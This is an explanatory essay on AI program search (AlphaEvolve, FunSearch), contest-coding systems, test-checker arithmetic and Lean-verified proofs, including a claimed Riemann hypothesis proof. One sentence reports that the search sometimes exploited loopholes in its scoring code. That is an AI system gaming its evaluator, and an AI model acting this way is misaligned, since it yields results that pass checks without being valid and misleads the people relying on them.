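AlphaEvolve can also work with several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helps even when the user cares about only one score. Programs that do well on different measures tend to have different structures, so prompts that include them contain a wider range of ideas.

The best-known early result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve produced a search program that found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but unlike Strassen's, they did not work when applied repeatedly to larger matrices. The evaluator rounded every coefficient to a whole or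 half number before checking the solution, so an approximate one could not pass.

The matrix result came from a program that searches for an answer rather than writing it out directly. AlphaEvolve often works in this "search mode". Each program gets the best answer found so far and a fixed time, perhaps 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Its score depends on the size of the improvement. One slow request to the language model can then lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

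### Sixty-seven problems

A few successes give little idea of how often a method works. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) gives a better measure because it reports every problem tried, including the ones where AlphaEvolve fell short. The 67 problems come from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Most concern how large or small some quantity can be, so an example with a better number counts as progress. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

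AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of the problems, matched it for 36 and fell short of it on the other 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. The improvements were small. Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of them in a few months, but that the team got comparable results in a day or two without being experts in many of the fields. The matches are harder to interpret because some of the known results are already the best possible.

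One of the improvements concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction and which mathematicians try to make as small as possible. The search used finite spaces whose coordinates run from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic modulo a prime p. The researchers wanted a single recipe for infinitely many primes, so they scored each program by the average size of its sets, relative to the space, over many large primes. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a recipe that uses (2p³ + 7p² − 1)/8 points whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, the smallest such prime, that is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier result had the same p³ and p² terms, so the improvement is only in the smaller terms.

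Testing a recipe on some primes, however many, cannot show that it works for all of them. Georgiev and colleagues therefore gave the program to Deep Think, another Google system, which derived the formula and a proof. A third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into Lean code that a computer could check. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so people had to check it by hand.

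A second case shows how much the result can depend on what the user tells the system. A Nikodym set is one where, for every point in the space, some line through the point has all its other points in the set. In a plane of q² points, where q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to build such sets with about q² − q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only some multiple of q log q points, which is far fewer than q^(3/2) when q is large, so its sets were larger. When the researchers told it only what size was possible, it immediately found much smaller sets, and it eventually matched the known size.

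In three dimensions, its first attempt used surfaces so complicated that Deep Think struggled to analyse them. The researchers simplified the idea by hand and found a better set than any previously known. Tao wrote a separate paper about it.

Georgiev and colleagues generally got much better results when an expert in the subject wrote the prompt. They also had to design the scoring code carefully, since the search sometimes exploited loopholes in it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. Preparation in the 67-problem study may therefore have taken only a few hours because the problems were well defined and the users were practised.

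Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the approach doesn't depend on Google's own software.

### Learning from the program

A program search returns a program, and people can sometimes learn things from it that they couldn't learn from a bare list of points. FunSearch's list of 512 points in dimension 8 was ordered by the priorities its function had assigned, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the first 128 points contained no zeros. They read the code to find out which points without zeros the program had chosen. The code repeatedly compared entries in matching positions, such as the second and the last. There are three such pairs, and a point without zeros was in the set exactly when at least two of its pairs had equal entries. The researchers worked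 out similar rules for the other 384 points and could then write down the whole set without the priority function.

The rules resembled those for the Hill cap, a 112-point set in dimension 6. Holden (2026), in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, explains the resemblance. Holden's construction starts with a cap set of s points that is unchanged by swapping the 1s and 2s in two chosen coordinates. If c of those points have zeros in both coordinates, the construction produces a cap set of 4(s + c) points in a space with two more dimensions. The Hill cap has s = 112 and c = 16, which gives 4 × 128 = 512 points, and a change of coordinates turns the result into FunSearch's set. Applied to a known 236-point set in dimension 7, the construction gives 1,104 points in dimension 9, where the previous record was 1,082.

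Reading another program led directly to a better search. Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension than about their size in any one dimension. If the maximum size in dimension n is roughly Cⁿ for large n, they want to know C. Any cap set gives a lower bound on C, because combining it with itself repeatedly produces cap sets in ever higher dimensions. The 512-point set gives C ≥ 512^(1/8), about 2.181, which is weaker than the bound of 2.196 from the Hill cap.

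The best bounds at the time came from admissible sets, which are instructions for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set in dimension 12 that raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The team saw in the program's code that it treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and that rotating the entries within a group didn't change a point's priority. They checked the set and found the same symmetry. Fewer than 1% of complete admissible sets of this kind are symmetric, yet all three successful runs had produced a symmetric one. The team then changed the skeleton to look only for symmetric sets. This made the search much smaller, so they could go up to dimension 24, where a set of 237,984 vectors raised the bound to 2.2202.

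In October 2025, Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who had worked on FunSearch, and several colleagues similarly used AlphaEvolve to look for pairs of permutations (orderings of n objects) that make a certain measure of complexity as large as possible. According to Quanta Magazine, an overnight run produced about 50 lines of Python, and Ellenberg noticed that the program could be simplified to about five lines when n was a power of 2. When the mathematicians analysed the short version, they discovered that the permutations lying between such a pair form a high-dimensional cube. They had not been looking for cubes, and nobody had noticed them in decades of work on permutations.

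Georgiev and colleagues say that the programs from search mode are hard to interpret, because the final answer often comes from a chain of specialised search programs, each improving on the previous one's result. People can still study the answer itself.

### Was FunSearch overrated?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) that the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. It seemed to Davis "one of the most niche and least promising" ways of applying AI to mathematics, with results not clearly more important than those of earlier systems. Davis saw essentially no reason to believe that it or any related technique would help with society's pressing scientific and engineering problems.

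Davis also objected to the credit given to the language model. He argued that nobody tells the model what problem it is working on or what the skeleton does. It receives two functions and produces a third, a million times, so even a model with superhuman mathematical ability could not use that ability. This slightly overstates the case, because the published skeleton has comments that mention cap sets, and the team's rules for building prompts don't remove them. But the prompt contains neither the definition of a cap set nor the code that builds one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree with Davis. They believe the model uses little context and describe it as a source of varied, valid programs with occasionally interesting ideas.

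Even so, the model contributed a good deal. In an experiment reported in the supplement, the team replaced it with hand-written random edits and searched for an admissible set of 3,003 vectors. After more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 vectors short. With the model, two of five runs found the whole set within about 2.5 million programs. According to figures Davis obtained from the team, the better of these two runs started 1,161 vectors short, was 468 short after 840 requests and 75 short after 88,548, and finished after 1,732,100.

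The model was not enough on its own. No run found the complete set when the team removed the skeleton, gave the model the same starting prompt every time, or kept a single population. With one example in the prompt instead of two, one of five runs succeeded. Five runs are too few to distinguish one success from two, but the full system also had better average scores.

Davis wondered whether reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the scores of its own attempts, would have done better. Alhussein Fawzi of the FunSearch team replied by email that the team had first tried it directly on cap sets, but it had not worked on large problems. They had not tried it on functions.

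Later work has supported some of these criticisms but not others. AlphaEvolve gives its models a description of the problem and works better with stronger models, which suggests that Davis identified a real weakness in FunSearch's design. The prediction about related techniques has held up less well. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google regularly uses the system to design its AI chips. According to the same report, the system also cut unnecessary writing to storage in a large Google database by 20%, reduced one kind of error in DNA sequencing by 30%, and improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, a classic problem in combinatorics.

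Of the two cap set records, Holden still listed 512 as the best known size in dimension 8 in November 2026. The other record, the lower bound on growth, has since been raised. *X-evolve* (2025), which also uses a language model to guide its search, raised it only from 2.2202 to 2.2203. Lu (2026), in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, credits Eric Naslund with a later bound of 2.22175 and then proves one of 2.2292. Lu's method is a recursive construction, not a program search, and its gain over Naslund's bound is more than three times the gain FunSearch made in 2023. The best upper bound is still much higher, at about 2.755.

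Davis was also right that the method suits only a limited class of problems. It needs a fast evaluator and a score that shows when one failed attempt is slightly better than another. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving because they saw no way to give partial credit for an unfinished proof. Several of the larger AI results since then have been in theorem proving. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists, among others, an OpenAI model's disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture.

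## How far can tests pick correct programs from many attempts?

FunSearch could build on its failed attempts because its evaluator scored them. Most software comes only with tests, which a program either passes or fails, and a program with one wrong character can fail every test, just as random text would. Without a score, a system can generate so many programs that some are probably correct, then use the tests to find them. DeepMind's AlphaCode took this approach to an extreme in 2022.

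### From a million programs to ten

AlphaCode wrote programs for programming contests. A contest problem describes a task in ordinary language and includes a few example tests, which are inputs with their correct outputs. The contest's server runs each submitted program on a larger set of hidden tests and reports whether it passed them all. Contestants receive time penalties for wrong submissions.

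*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the format with a problem called Backspace. The input is two strings, s and t. Someone types s letter by letter but can replace any keystroke with backspace, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must decide whether the result can be t. In the four examples, "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb", "aaa" can't become "aaaa", and "aababa" can become "ababa".

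Suppose the task is to decide whether typing a string s, with backspace pressed in place of some characters, can produce a string t. A program that only checks whether s ends with t passes all four example tests, but it is wrong. Typing "ab" and then pressing backspace instead of "c" turns "abc" into "a", yet the program returns "no" for this pair because "abc" does not end with "a".

AlphaCode went through four steps for each problem:

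1. Language models with up to 41 billion parameters wrote as many as a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To get more variety, the system put random topic labels and difficulty ratings into the prompts.
2. The system ran every program on the example tests and discarded the failures. With the largest model, about 0.73% of the samples survived on average, or 7,300 out of a million. On about 8% of the problems none survived.
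3. A separate model wrote new test inputs, without correct outputs. The system ran the surviving programs on these inputs and grouped together the ones that gave identical results.
4. The system submitted one program from the largest group, then one from the next largest, up to a limit of ten.

The third step uses tests whose answers nobody knows to group programs that behave alike. Li and colleagues suggest that correct programs collect in a large group because they tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many different ways. Grouping also saves submissions by avoiding sending the same solution twice in different wording.

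With a million samples per problem, AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the problems in its validation set, compared with 31.8% without the grouping. With a thousand samples per problem, it solved 21.0%, so a thousandfold increase added about 13 percentage points. The solve rate would have been much higher if the system could have submitted every sample, so in many cases it had written a correct program but failed to choose it.

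Li and colleagues also simulated AlphaCode's participation in ten contests held in December 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest website, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle, and its results in single contests ranged from the top 20.9% to the top 73.9%. It needed an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. In further runs without the limit of ten submissions per problem, its average rank rose to the top 48.8%, but it needed 28.8 submissions per solved problem.

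### Contest systems since AlphaCode

Its successor, AlphaCode 2, again drew up to a million programs per problem. Later systems have drawn far fewer. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two of them on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which allows 50 submissions per problem. The first, o1-ioi, closely followed AlphaCode's method. It sampled 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped them by their outputs on 256 generated inputs, and ranked the groups with a scoring formula tuned on earlier contests. It scored 213 points out of 600, while submitting programs chosen at random would have scored about 156. Submitting all 10,000 programs would have scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal.

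The second model, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to produce. This crude rule scored 395.64 points because o3 now did much of the checking within each attempt. When a result was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs on small inputs before answering.

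Large-scale selection was still worthwhile for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to generate 5,000 programs for each part of the 2025 IOI problems. They grouped the programs by behaviour and had the model compare pairs of groups in a tournament. This scored 446.75 points, enough for gold. AlphaCode's rule of taking the largest groups first scored 299.87, no better than choosing at random (300.10). Unlike AlphaCode, Samadi and colleagues did not first remove programs that failed the example tests, and their problems were harder, so large groups of programs may have shared the same mistake.

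Recent systems also use the contest's own verdicts to guide their next attempts. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) allows up to 50 rounds per part of a problem. Each round generates 40 new candidates from a prompt that includes the earlier verdicts. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe running a similar NVIDIA system unofficially during IOI 2026, under the contestants' time and submission limits. For each problem, the system generated 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the resulting scores to write the next 200. After four rounds, it generated 1,000 programs for the last ten submissions. It scored 535.4 points, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant.

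Those verdicts raise the score considerably. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the system averaged 343.9 points after its first ten submissions per problem and 502.0 after fifty. Submitting all 200 independent samples would have scored 505, so fifty submissions with feedback did almost as well as a perfect choice among 200 programs.

OpenAI's recent contest entries have used simpler software around the model. At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, two models wrote solutions and one of them chose what to submit, according to OpenAI, as quoted by Willison (2025). Together they solved all twelve problems, the hardest on the ninth submission. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division of the AtCoder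 World Tour Finals, including two that none of the twelve human finalists solved. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described the system as a model with a small harness for using more computing power during the contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

Contest systems have moved away from filtering a million blind guesses, though the openly documented ones still choose from hundreds or thousands of candidates. They all benefit from an unusually good checker that their designers didn't have to build. People who know the problem well write the hidden tests, and the server runs them on request, up to fifty times. A programmer at work rarely has such a checker and may have only a few hurriedly written tests.

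### How good are the tests?

Li and colleagues needed tests for the thousands of past problems in their dataset, CodeContests, but the public records were incomplete. Codeforces, for instance, doesn't fully display tests longer than about 400 characters, and it takes long inputs to expose slow programs. To find out how much the tests missed, they took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. They did the same with two datasets from other groups.

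| Dataset | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The AlphaCode team added tests to CodeContests by making small random changes to existing inputs, such as raising a number by one or swapping two letters. To establish the correct output for each new input, they ran 30 correct human solutions on it and kept the input only if all 30 agreed. They also dropped validation and test problems that still had too few tests. Among programs that passed the tests, the share that were wrong fell from 62% (31 of 50) to 4% (2 of 50). Accepting slow programs remained a serious weakness, because small changes to short inputs rarely produce long ones.

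The number of tests alone is a poor measure of their quality. APPS has almost three times as many tests per problem as HumanEval, but its tests accepted twice the share of wrong programs. Many tests may check the same case. The comparison is somewhat unfair to APPS, because its problems are harder and the researchers drew 10,000 samples for each, compared with 200 for HumanEval. Both differences make false accepts more likely.

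*CodeContests+* (2025), a later effort to generate better tests for such problems, measures, for each problem, the share of right programs that the tests accept and the share of wrong ones that they reject. The percentages in the table are instead shares of the accepted programs, but a short calculation connects them to these two rates.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect checker

Suppose a fraction p of a model's samples is right. Every right sample passes the tests, and a wrong one passes with probability f. Out of N samples, about Np right ones and N(1 − p)f wrong ones pass, so the share of accepted samples that are right is

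p / (p + (1 − p)f).

This is the formula from *Mining or Synthesis?*, rewritten to give the share of accepted answers that are right instead of the share that are wrong.

If one sample in a million is right on a hard problem, and the tests accept only one wrong program in 10,000, then a million samples contain about one right program, and about 100 wrong ones pass with it. Only about 1% of the accepted programs are right. On an easier problem, where one sample in a hundred is right, much worse tests that accept one wrong program in a hundred give a better result. Ten thousand samples contain 100 right programs, and 99 wrong ones pass, so about 50% of the accepted programs are right. This share depends on how f, the fraction of wrong programs that pass, compares with p, the fraction of samples that are right. When right programs are rare, the share is close to p/(p + f), which is one half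 when f equals p.

The number of samples, N, cancels out of the formula. Drawing ten times as many samples produces ten times as many correct programs and ten times as many wrong ones that pass the tests, and the user still can't tell them apart.

More samples do make it more likely that something passes at all. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, combines the two effects. If s = p + (1 − p)f is the probability that a sample passes, and the system hands in a randomly chosen accepted program, the chance that it hands in a right one is

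p/s × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

In the example where p and f are both one in a hundred, this chance is 1% with one sample, 9% with ten, 44% with a hundred and 50% with a thousand or more. When N is much smaller than 1/f, wrong programs seldom pass, so the tests work almost as well as perfect ones. The 50% ceiling only shows when N is larger, so a small trial can make the tests look better than they are.

AlphaCode kept improving up to a million samples because it could submit ten survivors, rather than one chosen at random, to a judge with better tests, and because grouping the survivors gave it some information about which were right. Both were necessary. If only one of 7,300 survivors were right, ten random picks would include it about once in 700 tries.

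### When more tests help

More samples can't raise the ceiling, so the user has to lower f. In the first example, suppose the user adds a second set of tests that also lets through one wrong program in 10,000, and that its mistakes are independent of the first set's. Together, the two sets let through one wrong program in 100 million, and the share of accepted programs that are right rises from 1% to 99%.

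Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose that 10 of the 100 wrong programs that passed the first set fail only on an empty list, and the second set doesn't contain an empty list either. Those ten pass again, along with the one right program, so about 9% of the programs that pass are right. A thousand more tests without an empty list wouldn't raise that share. A new kind of test (an extreme value, a much longer input, a comparison with a slow but simple program) therefore usually helps more than another hundred of the same kind.

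Additional tests can also reject correct programs if the tests' expected outputs are wrong. This is a particular risk when a language model writes the tests. One advantage of AlphaCode's grouping is that it needs only inputs, not expected outputs.

If a candidate must pass every test, adding a test can't let more wrong programs through, but adding voters to a majority vote can let through more wrong answers. Iyengar analyses votes among language models that judge answers, and their mistakes are far from independent. A third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Suppose half of all answers are right, and 90% of judges accept each right answer while 60% accept each wrong one. With a single judge, 60% of the accepted answers are right. With a very large panel, every answer gets a majority, so the figure falls to 50%. Extra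 votes lower the share of accepted answers that are right when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Iyengar found this with real judges on those mathematics problems, but not on a set of science questions.

### Can a weaker model catch up by trying again?

Repeated sampling is attractive because a hundred attempts by a small model may cost less than one by a large model. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether it can make small models as accurate as large ones. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks for which other researchers had produced much more thorough tests. They accepted a program if it passed the original tests, then used the more thorough tests to check whether it was correct. The models wrote at least 200 programs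 for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task.

The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Even with unlimited sampling, some models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, because GPT-4o's first attempt was right more often than their accepted programs were. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass the tests. Then 69% of its accepted programs are right, and no number of attempts will bring it level with a model that is right 80% of the time without tests.

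Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the wrong programs that had passed the original tests. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers, which went unnoticed because the tests contained only whole numbers. Another failed on empty input, and a third was too slow for long inputs. The wrong programs that passed also followed naming and commenting instructions less closely than the right ones.

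To account for the harm from wrong answers, a second experiment gave 1 point for a correct program, subtracted C points for a wrong one that passed the tests, and gave 0 for giving up. Submitting a program that is correct with probability q then earns q − (1 − q)C points on average, so with C = 4, submitting beats giving up only if q is above 80%. Extra attempts go mostly to the hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. With C = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, even though the calculation treated computing as free. With a high enough C, the best limit was zero attempts.

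The result has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. The tasks were short, humans wrote all the tests, and a small group of badly tested tasks caused much of the effect. For some models, including the Code Llama family, the share of wrong programs rose only slowly with the number of attempts, so more attempts were worthwhile at low values of C. Nobody tried to improve the tests or revise programs that had passed. The finding is about resampling with a fixed checker that passes some wrong programs. Recent contest systems differ because they get feedback from the judge.

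Newer work supports the ceiling but refines the explanation for it. Iyengar measured f, the chance that a wrong program passes, on CodeContests and the two collections from the 2024 study, and found that it is higher for stronger models. Their mistakes may be smaller and harder to catch. This finding and that of Stroebl and colleagues can both be true because stronger models also make far fewer mistakes. If a strong model is right 80% of the time and the tests pass 20% of its wrong programs, about 95% of its accepted programs are still right.

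In Iyengar's data, many samples from the small model Llama-3-8B included at least one right answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but a majority vote among the samples chose the right answer to only about 43%. Iyengar therefore recommends measuring p and f on a small set of tasks with known answers before deciding how to allocate a budget. Plans made this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible plan on new tasks, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

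Better selection also helps strong models. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), a checker model chose among eight programs per problem, which raised solve rates on five sets of contest problems by 6 to 10 percentage points over ordinary sampling. Choosing among 64 programs instead of eight added only 1 to 3 more points.

### Proving that a program is safe

If f is zero, no wrong program passes, and the formula gives 100% for any p above zero. One right program among a million samples would then be enough. Tests can't rule out every wrong program when the range of inputs is unlimited, but a mathematical proof can cover all the inputs at once.

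A program might copy data into a block of memory and keep a counter of the space left. The usual format for such counters can't hold negative numbers, so subtracting 4 when only 3 remain makes the counter wrap round to an enormous number. The program then behaves as if it had almost unlimited space and writes over other data. To catch this bug, a tester has to find an input that triggers it. A proof that the program is safe has to show that at least 4 remain before every such subtraction, whatever happened earlier. If the program lacks the necessary check, the proof can't be completed, and the step that fails points to the bug.

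Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for most software. In *Prediction*, the programmer and researcher Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to change that. He considered writing proofs one of their best applications because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof they produce.

РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes a project on this scale that Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, announced in October 2026. Many open-source libraries already come with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic's model Claude turned these tests into exact mathematical specifications, then wrote proofs that 239 entry points in 123 libraries will not crash under stated conditions. Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, checked the proofs, so nobody had to go through the code line by line. The proofs are about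 the compiled instructions that a processor executes, not the source code, so they don't depend on the compiler having translated the code correctly.

Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed, corrected them, and proved the corrected versions safe. In one, a counter in a decompression routine could fall below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so random inputs would be very unlikely to reach it. Others included a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

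The guarantees are narrower than the phrase "123 safe libraries" suggests. According to РБК-Украина, Anthropic stresses that each proof covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions written into it. An input that the specification leaves out could still cause a crash. The work so far covers only single-threaded programs with all their code in one file, compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of Linux. The proofs therefore don't rule out errors that arise when threads interfere with one another or when someone compiles the same library for a different processor.

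A program that never crashes can still be wrong. For example, an image decoder that returned a black rectangle for every file could be proved memory-safe, because it would never write outside its memory. The old fuzz tests mostly looked for crashes, so specifications derived from them have the same limit. To prove that the decoder shows the right picture, someone would first have to define the right picture mathematically.

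## What makes a proof acceptable if nobody can read it?

Mathematicians usually begin with an exact statement of what they want to prove, whereas nobody has a mathematical definition of the right picture for an image decoder. The difficulty for mathematicians is checking the proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Twelve referees for the journal *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then started a project to check every step by computer, which ran from January 2003 to August 2014.

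In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could do this by hand, but there are so many steps that software is necessary. The referees of the Kepler proof could at least read the argument, whereas a formal check doesn't require anyone to read the proof. In 2026, AI models produced proofs that passed such a check before any human had understood them.

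### How Lean works

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Its creator, de Moura, in *Lean*, gives a small example that fits on three lines:

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
example : odd 3 :=
  ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. The second line states that 3 is odd. The third line proves this by giving the value k = 1 and telling Lean to check by calculation that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If someone wrote 2 instead of 1, Lean would check whether 3 = 5 and report an error.

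Many programming languages sort data into types and reject a program that puts text where a number belongs. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating each statement as a type and each proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof then means checking that an object has the right type, which is mechanical.

In Lean, a large program called the elaborator translates what people write, including shortcuts such as "by decide", into a complete proof in a minimal language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that proof step by step. Mathematicians have written more than 50,000 lines of extensions to Lean, but they don't have to trust these extensions, or code from a language model, because the kernel should reject any faulty proof that either produces.

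Proofs also depend on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Roughly, its three standard axioms let a proof treat two statements that imply each other as equal, treat equivalent objects as equal after grouping them together, and choose an element from any nonempty collection. Users can add other axioms. They can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and the file will still compile with a warning, so successful compilation doesn't show that a proof is complete. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, and the list includes any that users added and shows whether the proof relies on "sorry".

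Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives this library as the main reason for using Lean rather than a similar language. The library saves work and gives mathematicians a common set of definitions that many of them have inspected. Inspection matters because a one-line statement, such as one about prime numbers in a curved space, may depend on thousands of lines of definitions, and it means what its author intended only if those definitions are correct.

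### Learning from a checker

The simplest way to connect a language model to Lean is a loop in which the model writes a proof, Lean tries to compile it, and the model revises it in response to the error messages. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also used Lean's verdicts to train the model. The training had four parts:

1. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. It made many versions of each, which gave tens of millions of formal statements.
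2. A second model, the prover, tried to prove or disprove each statement one step at a time. After each step, Lean displayed what remained to be shown, and a search program decided which of the partial proofs to extend.
3. When Lean accepted a complete proof, the prover trained on it.
4. The improved prover returned to the statements it had failed on, some of which were now within its reach.

Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm. A mistranslated problem is usually still a definite mathematical statement, so a proof or disproof of it is correct and useful for practice.

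For each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof repeated this process using only variants of that problem. It generated huge numbers of them, such as special cases and simplified versions, trained on the ones it proved, and then returned to the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. The comparison with the students is loose because people had translated the problems into Lean by hand and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, whereas the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. *Nature* published the results in November 2025,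 according to a timeline by the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

By then AlphaProof had reached its limits with the four-dimensional Kakeya proof, which involved elliptic curves. Less than a year later, an internal Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which elliptic curves are central. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who was leading a human project with the same aim, reported this in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The theorem was the last entry on a list of 100 that had served as a benchmark for proof assistants for twenty years. The tools have also become widely available. Taylor offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers in Lean.

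A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is a translation of an argument that mathematicians have understood since the 1990s, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not translated from an argument that mathematicians already understood.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

For numbers s greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians extend it to all other complex numbers except s = 1. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that these other points all have real part 1/2. If that is true, the primes are spread along the number line about as regularly as they could be.

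Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 in an untitled four-page note. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann* reports that the note lists 20 dated steps between 6 October and 16 November. Anthropic's Claude had previously tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, although Anthropic reports that the attempt led to an unexpected new result on a related question. This time Alpöge chose the direction and the analogies to explore. The work started from a version of the hypothesis for finite number systems that mathematicians had already proved.

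Alpöge says that Claude was far ahead near the end. The proof uses chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, and Claude suggested how long a chain should be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge admits he has only a limited command of some of the mathematics involved.

Alpöge also tried to produce a version in ordinary language. It grew to more than 250,000 pages, which the note calls an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*. Alpöge therefore published only the Lean code. It has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, packed into 14 archives, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

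Formal proofs are usually much longer than the human proofs they follow. The ratio of the two lengths is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Here the ratio seems to have been modest, since 17.4 million lines for 250,000 pages is about 70 lines per page. The formal proof's length came mainly from the argument as Alpöge and Claude first found it, and much less from translating it into Lean.

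### Checking seventeen million lines

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard explained in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) which tests AI-generated Lean code needs before anyone can rely on it. The tests address four questions: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day or so of the release.

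The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it the year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of a project to formalise the zeta function and its relatives. The statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exception for 1 is a technicality, because functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, even where the usual mathematical function has none. Experts in both Lean and number theory had examined this definition before any proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to fit one. It is one line long, and it is the only part of the proof that people have to read.

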